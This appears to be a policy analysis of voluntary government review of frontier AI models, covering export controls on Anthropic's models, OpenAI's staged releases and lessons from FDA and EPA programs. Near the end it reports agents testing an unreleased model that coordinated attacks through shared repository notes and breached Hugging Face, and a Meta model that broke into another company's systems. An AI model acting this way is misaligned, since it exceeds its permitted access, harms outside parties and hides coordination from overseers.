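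On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. The list covered roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Fable stayed offline. Lutnick wrote in the letter, "I reserve the right to reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He could also change the list at any time. On 30 June he wrote to Brown that neither model needed a license any longer (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and Fable returned on 1 July.

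Anthropic announced four commitments on the day the controls ended:

- It would give government testers expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its own engineers working alongside.
- It would quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and let them test the fixes.
- It would set up teams for joint research and supply computing power for government testing.
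- It would work toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The company described these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentions a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" without giving details, so outsiders can't tell which of the four, if any, were conditions for getting the models back.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they enable, how easy they are to turn into an attack and how easy they are to find. Amazon's finding might have scored low on such a scale, and the two sides would at least have been using the same measure of severity.

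### Does the law cover a model that never leaves the country?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends privately to tell a single company that it needs a license for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately, without the public comment that usually precedes a new rule. Kessler told the House committee that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications, don't have to sign off on these letters. Commerce has regularly used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains, but it had never used export controls to limit access to an AI model.

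Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). He relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence uses in a set of countries that includes China and Russia, but the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

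The main legal dispute is about what counts as an export. When someone in Toronto sends Fable a question, Anthropic's servers run the model and send back an answer, but the model's weights stay where they are. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export (a "deemed export"), but there has to be a release. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release by itself, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

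Commerce could answer that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers and training their own model on them. Anthropic has itself complained about this practice, distillation. The Harvard essay argues that this answer is weak because the rules already exempt a similar case. Giving a foreigner the machine-readable form of a program isn't a deemed export, even though a determined engineer could use it to reconstruct the source code.

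Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government, though he wrote before the letter became public. He thought the government's authority was clearest for the weights, and that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. He doubted that remote use was itself an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

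No court has ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer whose Canadian teams had lost access, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to throw it out (The Next Web (2026)). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, Legion's law firm. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing over the controls.

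Anthropic did win its separate case over the Pentagon's blacklisting on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that the "supply chain risk" label was unlawful and violated the company's constitutional rights, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports. The ruling shows that courts will examine a national-security claim against an AI company, but it came months after the blacklisting. A developer whose new model is offline can't easily wait that long, so a strong legal argument may do little to reduce its losses.

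### OpenAI's staggered release and what followed

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to about 20 organizations. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that customers had to get government clearance first.

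In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. It accepted the limits because it thought they were "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 did not reach the "critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in the company's safety policy.

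CAISI carried out more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. When Axios reported that the administration had approved the launch, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. Both descriptions are partly true. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen a competitor lose its best model for refusing a request.

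OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first it rated "critical" for hacking. The company slowed the release to add safety tests, then launched the model in stages in early September, starting with a limited set of organizations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the government had reviewed Astra beforehand and asked for no changes (The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026)). Astra went through review more easily than GPT-5.6, even though it was more capable. By then, the framework was complete and officials had more practice.

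Anthropic also kept releasing models in both lines that the government had shut down. In November, it launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*).

### Why one order can push developers both ways

The June order could raise both risks in the participation condition. A developer might now think intervention is more likely if it stays out of review (p0) and also if it takes part (p1). The table uses the same hypothetical developer as before, which would lose $300m from an intervention and $40m from a review with a four-day delay.

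| What the developer concludes from June | p0 | p1 | Value of the lower risk | Does it submit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 20% | 5% | $45m | Yes |
| Officials will punish firms that stay out | 40% | 5% | $105m | Yes |
| Officials will act more often, and review protects less | 40% | 30% | $30m | No |

Review has to lower the chance of intervention by just over 13 percentage points to cover its $40m cost. In the last row, it lowers the chance by only 10 points, so it does not cover that cost.

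Officials tried to direct the threat at firms that stay out. Asked at the July hearing how the government could get the next developer to come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's pathway. This threat raises p0. But Anthropic had shown its model to the government and lost it anyway, and Kessler offered no matching assurance to firms that took part in review.

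The Fable case is better evidence that review failed to protect Anthropic than that review caused its trouble. The trigger was Amazon's report, which would have reached Bessent whether or not officials had previewed the model. The Mythos case is more worrying for a developer. Anthropic told officials which partners would get the model, and additions to that list reportedly damaged officials' trust in the company. A company that disclosed less might have avoided that dispute, at least until the government learned about the partners from someone else.

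Review can also reduce how much a developer loses from an intervention. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited release before its public release, whereas Anthropic, days after filing to sell shares to the public, had to withdraw a product that customers were already using. Suppose the developer in the table's last row would lose only $100m from a restriction agreed before launch, because nobody depends on the model yet. Its expected loss is then $30m with review (30% of $100m) and $120m without it (40% of $300m). Review saves it $90m, so it is worth the $40m after all. OpenAI may have reasoned similarly in June.

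### The commitment problem

A government that wants to see unreleased models has good reason to promise not to use what it learns against the developer, but that reason disappears once it has the model. Economists call this a commitment problem. The government may later find that its promise is no longer worth keeping, and developers can foresee this.

Suppose that testers find a flaw in a submitted model. Officials think that restricting the model would prevent $2 billion in harm and cost $500 million in lost business and angry allies (all figures are invented). Before the review, they would have promised not to restrict the model so that the developer would submit it. Now restricting it would leave the country $1.5 billion better off, so they restrict it. They may have meant the promise when they made it, and they may even be right to break it. But a developer that foresees this will put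 little trust in the promise, and may never submit the flawed model.

Wanting future submissions can give the government a reason to keep its promise to developers. If breaking the promise would lead other developers to withhold their models, and officials valued those lost reviews at $2 billion, they would do better to keep it unless breaking it was worth more than that. This incentive is strongest when the same officials expect to be in charge for years, and weak in an emergency, when the immediate harm looks larger than any later loss. The testers may also have no say in the decision. CAISI could want to protect its relationship with a developer while Lutnick, the NSA or the president cares more about the immediate danger.

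The government had made no promise to Anthropic that its actions in June could have broken. The order of 2 June preserved the Commerce Department's existing powers, and Lutnick reserved the right to change his mind even as he loosened the controls. An investor with CFIUS clearance doesn't face the uncertainty of later government action, but Meta did, and the FTC sued it over purchases the agency had already reviewed. AI developers are in Meta's position, except that the government can act against them faster, within an afternoon.

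Threats don't have the same problem. After June, developers can easily believe that the government will act against a model that alarms it, because it has already done so and had its own reasons to. They have much less evidence that it will hold back when it would rather act. Officials can therefore raise p0 with a single statement at a hearing, but to lower p1 they have to show restraint repeatedly, and Astra's passing without incident is only one example.

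### What developers have done since

The two companies most affected acted in ways that fit the view that fear of an order keeps developers in review. Anthropic responded to the shutdown by offering the government more access. OpenAI accepted limits that it openly disliked, then submitted its next major model. One person familiar with the Fable dispute had predicted to Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House."

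Developers' public praise is less informative, because a company whose model is awaiting release has a strong reason to be polite. Altman called the Astra review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), but he said this while Lutnick was interviewing him at a G20 meeting.

Meta's conduct, though, is weak evidence that the Fable order didn't make staying out look dangerous. If it had, Meta would probably have hurried to reach an agreement with CAISI, but it still hadn't announced one by early December. Meta may have concluded that an agreement wouldn't protect it, or that its models weren't strong enough to be at risk. An administration official had told Axios in June that no other company's model passed the bar set by Mythos.

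A second hint comes from Britain. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was Anthropic's second such refusal in a month. The institute can't protect a company from Lutnick, and it had publicized a weakness in Fable on launch day, so a developer might well see more risk than benefit in letting it test. But the models' unauthorized actions during the institute's July tests could also have discouraged the companies.

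These are too few cases to measure either effect. Suppose a developer had a 90% chance of submitting each major model before June, and the Fable order cut this to 60%. The developer would still submit two models in a row 36% of the time, compared with 81% before. OpenAI's two submissions are therefore only modest evidence that the order did no damage. Anthropic is a poor guide to other firms because it was already in a bitter dispute with the administration. Several other things also changed that summer, including the framework and the models' hacking skills, and any of them could have kept developers in review.

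Participation could also weaken without outsiders noticing. A developer could keep submitting every model but do so later, share fewer details of its safeguards, or withhold its own worst findings. In public announcements, it would look as cooperative as it did before June.

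## Which firms and products do voluntary schemes miss?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs two voluntary safety reviews with very different participation rates. Nearly every company that sells food from a genetically engineered crop has consulted the agency first, but companies that put new ingredients in food often don't notify it. Neither review offers a safe harbor, so that can't explain the difference.

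### Engineered crops

A crop developer can meet FDA scientists early to learn what data they will want. It then does its own safety assessment and sends the agency a summary. Officials consider, for example, whether the plant contains a new toxin or allergen. Once they are satisfied, they write to the developer that they have no questions about the assessment. According to FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties*, they also remind the developer in this letter that it is still legally responsible for the food's safety. The American seed industry's trade association, ASTA (2026), advises developers not to expect an exhaustive review.

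The FDA completed its first consultation in 1994. National Law Review's *FDA Encourages Participation in Voluntary Plant Biotechnology Consultation Program* reports a total of 184 by 2019. In 2001 the FDA said that all the engineered food and feed sold in the United States up to then had gone through the program. FDA's *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* (2001) nevertheless proposed requiring developers to notify the agency at least 120 days before selling a product. The rule never took effect, and developers still routinely take part in the voluntary program.

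### Ingredients that nobody has to report

A 1958 law requires companies to get FDA approval for food additives but exempts any substance that qualified experts generally recognize as safe (GRAS) for its intended use. A company can decide for itself that an ingredient qualifies and start selling it. Since 1997, companies have been able to send the FDA a notice explaining their reasoning. If officials find no problem, they send the company a "no questions" letter much like the one for crops.

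The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined this system in *FDA Should Strengthen Its Oversight of Food Ingredients* (2010). It counted 274 notices from 1998 to 2008, about 25 a year. FDA officials could not estimate how many ingredients companies had introduced without telling the agency. One international food company said it made about five such decisions a year without notifying the FDA, usually for new uses of familiar substances. GAO recommended requiring companies to give the FDA basic information about every decision. *Ten years post-GAO assessment, FDA remains uninformed of potentially harmful GRAS substances* (2020) found that the agency had dealt with only a few of GAO's criticisms.

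GAO also pointed out that investigators can rarely trace an illness to one ingredient among many. A company's p0, the chance of intervention if it skips review, is therefore close to zero.

Companies had filed 1,309 notices by March 2025, according to FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, an economic analysis of a proposal to make notices compulsory. The agency estimated that another 2,000 ingredients were unreported. This is the midpoint between a minimum of 1,000, taken from a 2011 study of human food, and an assumed maximum of 3,000 for human and animal food together. Companies would then have reported about 40% of all the ingredients, or 57% using the minimum and 30% using the maximum. These shares are rough, because only the 2011 estimate is based on research and some companies filed more than one notice for the same ingredient.

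The analysis lists another 1,740 flavors that companies sell after review by a trade association's expert panel. GAO found that the association routinely told the FDA about its decisions, so officials know about many of these flavors even though nobody filed a notice.

| | Engineered crops | GRAS ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 184 consultations by 2019 | 1,309 notices by March 2025 |
| Share of products reported | Nearly all, according to the FDA | Roughly 30% to 57% |
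| Result of a successful review | A letter saying the FDA has no questions | A letter saying the FDA has no questions |
| Safe harbor | None | None |

Companies that file a notice can avoid a negative finding by asking the agency to stop evaluating it. Of the 1,215 notices no longer pending, 231 ended this way, 961 ended in a "no questions" letter, and only 23 ended in a finding that the company had not justified its conclusion. A company that stopped the evaluation could still sell the ingredient, and so could one that received a negative finding, if it stood by its conclusion.

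### Do buyers explain the difference?

One explanation is that grain buyers and importing countries insist on review of engineered crops, while nobody insists on it for ingredients. Grain from many farms is mixed in the same silos and ships, so one unapproved variety can get a whole cargo rejected. In 2013 China began turning away American corn because some of it contained Viptera, an insect-resistant variety from the seed company Syngenta that American regulators had cleared but China had not. Farmers and grain handlers sued, and Syngenta later agreed to pay $1.51 billion.

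That case shows how expensive a missing approval can be, but the missing approval was China's, and an FDA letter would not have helped. The letter probably matters to foreign buyers less directly, as evidence that the crop's home regulator has looked at it. In a 2019 statement that ABLE India reposted as *US FDA's senior officials express importance of plant biotechnology consultation program*, FDA officials said consultations had built consumer confidence in the United States and abroad, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. Cochran's *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* describes another attraction for developers, a credential stating that they met the "prevailing standard of care".

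Demand for review varies within the ingredient business, and so does participation. Officials and industry representatives told GAO that food manufacturers may require or prefer ingredients that the FDA has reviewed, so a "no questions" letter helps an ingredient maker sell to them. The international company that did not notify the FDA was marketing food itself and had no manufacturer to satisfy. Notices for human food also became more common, rising to about 59 a year between 2009 and March 2025, although they remained voluntary.

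Makers of food packaging rarely file GRAS notices for substances that touch food, because a separate FDA notification program gives them market exclusivity. In this case, the direct benefit of review (B) determines which program a company chooses.

Buyers can't be the only reason crop developers take part, though. A developer usually needs permission from the Agriculture Department to grow an engineered plant in field trials, so regulators know about it years before it reaches a shop. A few large companies develop most of these crops and expect to deal with the FDA again. They also face a legal risk, because a new protein in the plant that isn't generally recognized as safe needs formal approval. All of this gives developers more to lose by not telling the FDA about a crop. The two programs differ in so many ways that we can't tell from their records how much each difference matters.

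### The reform begun in 2025

In March 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told the FDA to explore ending companies' freedom to decide for themselves whether an ingredient is safe, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA’s Proposed Self-GRAS Rule May Take Ingredients Off the Table* (2026). The agency proposed a milder change on 11 August 2026. Companies would have to notify the agency, but they could sell an ingredient before filing and during the review, according to Henderson's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notifications for Ingredients Introduced to U.S. Food Supply* (2026). For one year, they could use a shorter form to report ingredients already on the market.

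Companies that didn't notify the FDA would face only a weak penalty. A missed notice would not make an ingredient illegal, and the FDA would only consider it as a factor when choosing which substances to examine. Harrison and Smith (2026), in *FDA's Proposed Mandatory GRAS Rule*, argue that companies with strong safety records would comply and those with the weakest evidence would not, since the FDA can't penalize a missing notice until it discovers the ingredient. Harrison and Smith are lawyers who advise food companies, but Consumer Reports, which represents consumers, also complained about the lack of enforcement.

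Harrison and Smith give the example of tara flour, which was associated with about 400 adverse events. The FDA found no indication that the company responsible had decided that the flour was generally recognized as safe. A duty to report such decisions would have caught the product only if the company had made one and reported it. The FDA's estimate of how many companies would be affected assumes that companies that don't file resemble those that do, which is doubtful if they don't file because their evidence is weak.

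The rule may also fail in court. In 2016 the FDA said it lacked express authority to require these notices, and AGG expects a significant legal challenge (*Self-GRAS No More?*, 2026). Officials defended the plan at a webinar in October (Sherman, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*, 2026). The comment period runs until 9 December 2026, so notice remains voluntary for now.

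### Who joined industrial programs

A program can attract many members and still change little if the firms that join would have improved anyway or don't improve at all. Two programs to reduce industrial pollution show both problems.

In 1991, the EPA launched the 33/50 program, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The agency invited more than 7,500 companies, and about 1,300 joined. They included many of the largest polluters, so the program covered a much larger share of the pollution than of the companies. National releases had halved by 1994, a year early. But the baseline was three years older than the program, so the program got credit for cuts that companies had made before it began.

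Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied 123 chemical companies from 1991 to 1993 to try to isolate the program's effect. They first estimated what made a company likely to join, then used the results to correct for differences between members and non-members. Companies joined for public recognition and technical help, and to avoid future liability and compliance costs. The program left releases of the chemicals it targeted about 28% lower than they would otherwise have been. It reduced members' current return on investment but raised investors' expectations of their long-run profits.

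Innes and Sam also found that members cut their pollution. The EPA described the program as "enforcement neutral". As with the Audit Policy, the government promised nothing, but members got fewer inspections afterwards. The prospect of lighter scrutiny seems to have encouraged companies to join.

Later research was less favorable. Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?*, excluded two of the program's 17 chemicals from the analysis because a separate law was already phasing them out to protect the ozone layer. Without those two, members in several major industries did no better than non-members. Much of the program's apparent success may therefore have come from the legal phase-out.

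The chemical industry's own program, Responsible Care, did worse. American chemical makers adopted it in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's main trade association had to commit to codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. At first, no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association did not expel those that didn't.

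*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) followed about 3,600 facilities owned by 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, comparing each facility's toxic emissions with those of similar-sized facilities in the same industry. Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, started out dirtier than comparable non-members and improved more slowly after the program began. The study can't show what members would have done without the program, but it found no sign that joining helped.

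A dirty company can gain more from a label than a clean one, because it has a worse reputation to repair. Suppose the label is worth $8m to such a company, membership costs $1m and meeting the standard would cost $5m (invented figures). The company gains $2m if it joins and improves, but $7m if it joins and changes nothing. If the association checks its members and takes the label away from any that haven't improved, the company will improve only if its chance of being caught is above 62.5%, which is the $5m it would save divided by the $8m it would lose. Members that don't improve also hurt those that do, since customers learn to distrust the label.

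An agreement with CAISI could become a label of this kind, because a developer could sign one, withhold the model it is worried about from review, and still be counted as cooperating.

### Open-weight models and their makers

Like the crop companies, the largest American AI developers are few and known to officials, and they expect to need the government's goodwill again. The makers of open-weight models are more numerous and harder to reach, and the White House framework reportedly leaves their models out. Nolan found that even companies working with such models weren't sure whether they could submit one for review.

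The case for leaving out companies that are trying to catch up with the leaders is that they would face fewer obstacles. Review has fixed costs, which weigh more heavily on a small firm. Suppose a startup would lose $30m if the government intervened against its model, and review would cut the chance of that by 15 percentage points. Review would then save the startup an expected $4.5m. If preparing the model for testers costs $5m, review isn't worthwhile even if it causes no delay. But the startup could decline to join a voluntary scheme, so excluding it helps only if officials would otherwise have pressed it to take part or treated a refusal as suspicious.

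Customers may, however, come to see review as a seal of approval. Nolan relays the argument that leaving out open models may push buyers toward "government-approved" closed ones. Similarly, some food manufacturers want the FDA's ingredient letters even though the letters don't approve anything. A bank choosing an AI model might reason the same way, and an open-weight developer would have no equivalent letter to show. The risk is still mostly hypothetical because the government hasn't published the names of participants. It would become serious if large buyers, including federal agencies, started asking for proof of review.

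Smaller firms also had little chance to shape the terms. A person familiar with the August briefing told Nolan that only a handful of companies attended, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Rules written around such companies may suit developers that already have secure facilities and staff in Washington.

The framework's exclusion of open-weight models is hard to defend on security grounds. If testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model after release, its developer can add safeguards or switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. Review before release is therefore most useful for open-weight models, at least those close to the frontier.

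### Developers abroad

Many of those models come from China. Nolan names Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as the companies whose open-weight releases worry Washington most. Changing the framework to admit open models would probably not bring these companies in. American officials can restrict the use of a Chinese model in the United States, but they can't stop its developer from publishing it elsewhere. The developer would lose less from American intervention than a company whose main market is the United States, so it has less reason to seek protection from it.

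A Chinese developer that plans to publish its model's weights would have less need for secrecy than OpenAI. But submitting the model for review would still give a rival government early notice of what it can do, and Beijing might object.

CAISI doesn't need permission to test an open-weight model once it is public. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that compared the abilities and security of several DeepSeek models with those of American ones. Such tests can warn American users about a model's weaknesses, but they happen too late for one of the main purposes of early access under the June order, which is to give utilities and software companies time to prepare before attackers get the model.

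### Models in use before release

A review tied to release also misses what a company does with a model beforehand. Developers use unreleased models for their own programming and research and run them as agents during tests, so a model can cause harm before it becomes a product.

OpenAI's security researchers traced a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, back to early May 2026, when agents evaluating an unreleased model struggled with their assigned security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. According to a conference account relayed by Nolan, the notes became a kind of message board where agents shared partial methods of attack and divided up the work. A review before the model's release would have come too late to prevent the breach.

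Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test, after an outside contractor mistakenly left the model with internet access. In both cases the testing created the danger, so moving a government review earlier would help only if the testers' systems were secure.

The White House framework probably does little to close this gap. Officials asked for models that are nearly ready for launch, and the reported limits on employees' access apply only during the review. If a developer finishes training a model in May and submits it in September, its staff and agents could use it for about four months before the government sees it.

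The FDA faced a similar problem with crops. Plants in field trials can spread pollen or get mixed into harvested grain, so traces of a new protein can enter the food supply before the developer has consulted the agency. In 2006 the FDA created an earlier review for such proteins. It covers only accidental, low-level exposure, and the FDA still expects the developer to complete a full consultation before selling the crop. A government could similarly ask an AI company for a short report when the company first gives a powerful new model access to its internal systems, followed by full testing before release.

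The FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, would go further. Licensed private auditors would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary if they found an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary could then restrict the model, even if it was still in development (Sexton, 2026, *Check Before Launch*). Sexton, who wants compulsory vetting, objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model is safe before its public release.

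### How much can CAISI review?

Even if every developer volunteered, CAISI might not be able to test every model properly. Its budget is $15 million, which Sexton considers too small for reliable, systematic assessment. He wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year. The same figure appears in the original draft of the Great American AI Act and in a proposal from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. If each employee cost $300,000 a year in pay and overheads (an invented figure), the current budget would cover 50 people and leave nothing for computing.

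CAISI had completed about 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since its first agreements with developers 20 months earlier. That pace may not cover every release, even though only a few companies make frontier models, because each company releases several models a year, often in more than one version, and changes them after launch. Some of the evaluations were also of models that were already public.

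Launches can also bunch together. Suppose CAISI has 20 people who can test frontier models, and each review needs ten of them for a month. It could handle 24 reviews a year if submissions were evenly spaced. If three developers submit models in the same week, one has to wait a month, or all three get a less thorough review.

In the running example, a review that delays the launch by four days leaves the firm $5m better off. If the firm also has to wait two days for testers, it ends up $5m worse off and should not take part. A shortage of testers can therefore reduce participation as well as the quality of reviews.

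The FDA's ingredient program shows how quickly a shortage of review capacity can develop. GAO found that the agency finished 79% of its reviews within 180 days from 1998 to 2004, but only 44% from 2005 to 2008. Officials blamed tight budgets, growing demands on staff and the loss of key people. The delays did little harm to ingredient makers because they could keep selling while they waited. An AI developer that holds back its launch during review can't sell the new product in the meantime.

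The government also has testers outside CAISI. The NSA leads the classified cyber benchmark, and other agencies lend specialists. Anthropic has promised computing power for government tests. Help from developers lets the government do more testing on the same budget, but it favors companies that can afford to provide it over small developers that want a review but can't offer to pay for the computers. A reviewer with few staff also has good reason to spend their time on the most capable models.

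## Could an AI review promise that a cleared model will be left alone?

CAISI cannot restrict a model, so its promise to leave one alone would give a developer very little protection. Most of the officials who can restrict a model work elsewhere, and only a law could bind all of them. The promise would also need conditions, because a model that seemed safe during review may not stay safe.

### Whom could a promise bind?

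The Commerce Secretary could offer more than CAISI can, because the Secretary also oversees the export-control bureau, whose letter took Fable 5 offline in June. The Secretary could promise not to send such a letter about a cleared model. But a president could order the Secretary to restrict the model anyway, as President Trump did in June, and the next Secretary could drop the promise.

Commerce does not control what other agencies buy. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a 5 June national security directive requiring agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A developer could therefore pass every safety test and still lose its federal customers over its terms of use.

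A federal agency can't waive state AI laws such as California's SB 53. That law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026).

| Who could still act | What they could do | What would bind them |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Publish its findings or pass them on | A binding agreement, which the 2024 memoranda were not |
| Commerce's export-control bureau | Require a license | A policy or rule from the Secretary, while it lasts |
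| Defense and other agencies | End contracts or blacklist the company | An order from the president, while it lasts |
| A later president | Withdraw earlier orders and instruct agencies to act | A statute |
| States | Enforce their own AI laws | A federal statute that overrides them |
| Judges in private lawsuits | Award damages | A statute that limits liability |

Congress has come closest to such a statute with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that it has not passed. Section 8 would create a procedure for emergency orders against AI models. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk only through that procedure. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

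But the bill leaves gaps. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. An official who cited a smaller danger, or military use by a foreign government, could argue that the existing export powers still applied. Congress could also create another way to restrict models later. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

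### Why can't clearance be permanent?

CFIUS can promise to leave a deal alone partly because a completed deal stays much as the Committee reviewed it. An AI developer can change its product at any time, by retraining the model, loosening a filter or connecting the model to customers' email. Even if the developer changes nothing, an outsider may find a new way past the safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did within days of Fable's release.

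Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance each month that someone finds a serious way past a cleared model's safeguards. The chance of this happening at least once is about 22% over a year and 38% over two. If it happened and clearance were permanent, the government could do nothing about the model.

A clearance that officials could revoke whenever they liked would avoid that danger but do little for the developer. In the running example, a revocable clearance that lowered the chance of intervention from 20% to 15% would be worth $15m, less than the $40m that even a fast review costs.

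A useful clearance would have to remain in force when political attitudes in Washington changed, but be revocable if new evidence of danger appeared. Five clauses could achieve most of this.

### What the clearance would cover

The first clause would tie the clearance to one version of the model, its safeguards and the terms of its release. Suppose CAISI clears version 2.0 with a particular classifier, for registered customers who use it through the developer's servers. The developer could then sell that product without worrying that officials will reconsider the same evidence. The developer would need another review to remove the classifier or let the model control customers' bank accounts.

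Under such a promise, the public would give up the chance to correct a reviewer's bad judgment on old evidence. A developer could abuse the clause by passing off a major change as routine maintenance. Officials could also treat every small repair as a new model, which would make developers reluctant to fix anything.

A published rule about which model changes require another evaluation would limit both problems. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, calls for clear thresholds to determine when a later version needs one. A change that only strengthens the safeguards should need no more than a quick check.

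A promise to leave cleared models alone is a poor fit for open-weight models, because reviewers would have to judge them as if they had no safeguards or terms of release, and would need to be more confident in their answer.

### When officials could reopen it

Under the second clause, officials could reopen a clearance on three grounds:

- The developer gave them false or incomplete information.
- It changed the model, the safeguards or the release beyond what the clearance allowed.
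- New evidence showed that the released model gave people a dangerous ability that the reviewers had not accounted for.

Under such a promise, a new president, a quarrel over a Pentagon contract or second thoughts about the original tests would not be enough to reopen a cleared model's review. This would protect the developer from politics but expose the public to any danger outside the listed grounds for reopening.

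New evidence is the ground officials could most easily stretch. A competitor might send them an exaggerated report, or they might single out a company they disliked. Government testers should therefore have to reproduce the finding and try the same technique on comparable models. But a developer shouldn't escape action just because its rivals' models are equally dangerous. If five models could all help someone attack a power grid, officials should be able to act against all five on the same terms.

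Anthropic (2026) proposed similar limits in its Advanced AI Framework, published two days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived. An agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards. It could act only on listed violations, such as an independent evaluator's finding that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own assessment of the risk.

It also matters who decides whether a ground for reopening a clearance applies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that because the NSA both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, there is no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Such a center could also check decisions to reopen a clearance.

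### Notice and time for repairs

Before suspending a cleared model, officials would have to tell the developer what was wrong and give it time to fix the problem. This could turn a long shutdown into a few days of limited service. Attackers could exploit the flaw in the meantime, so officials would need an exception for emergencies. Officials might overuse that exception by treating ordinary flaws as emergencies, and a developer might drag out the repair period by offering one weak patch after another.

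The FRONTIER Act contains a detailed version of this clause. The Commerce Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too imminent for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing. A provisional order would expire within 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to share the evidence and justify the order. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Every order would have to state what the developer must do, or what must change, for it to end.

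But courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final one replaced it. A developer that asked for a hearing on the first day could wait 30 days for a decision, and the order could last another seven days. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, so an unjustified order under the bill could last twice as long without a judge examining it. Under one option in Anthropic's framework, the agency would have to sue before it could restrict a model, and any emergency restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

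### A deadline for the reviewers

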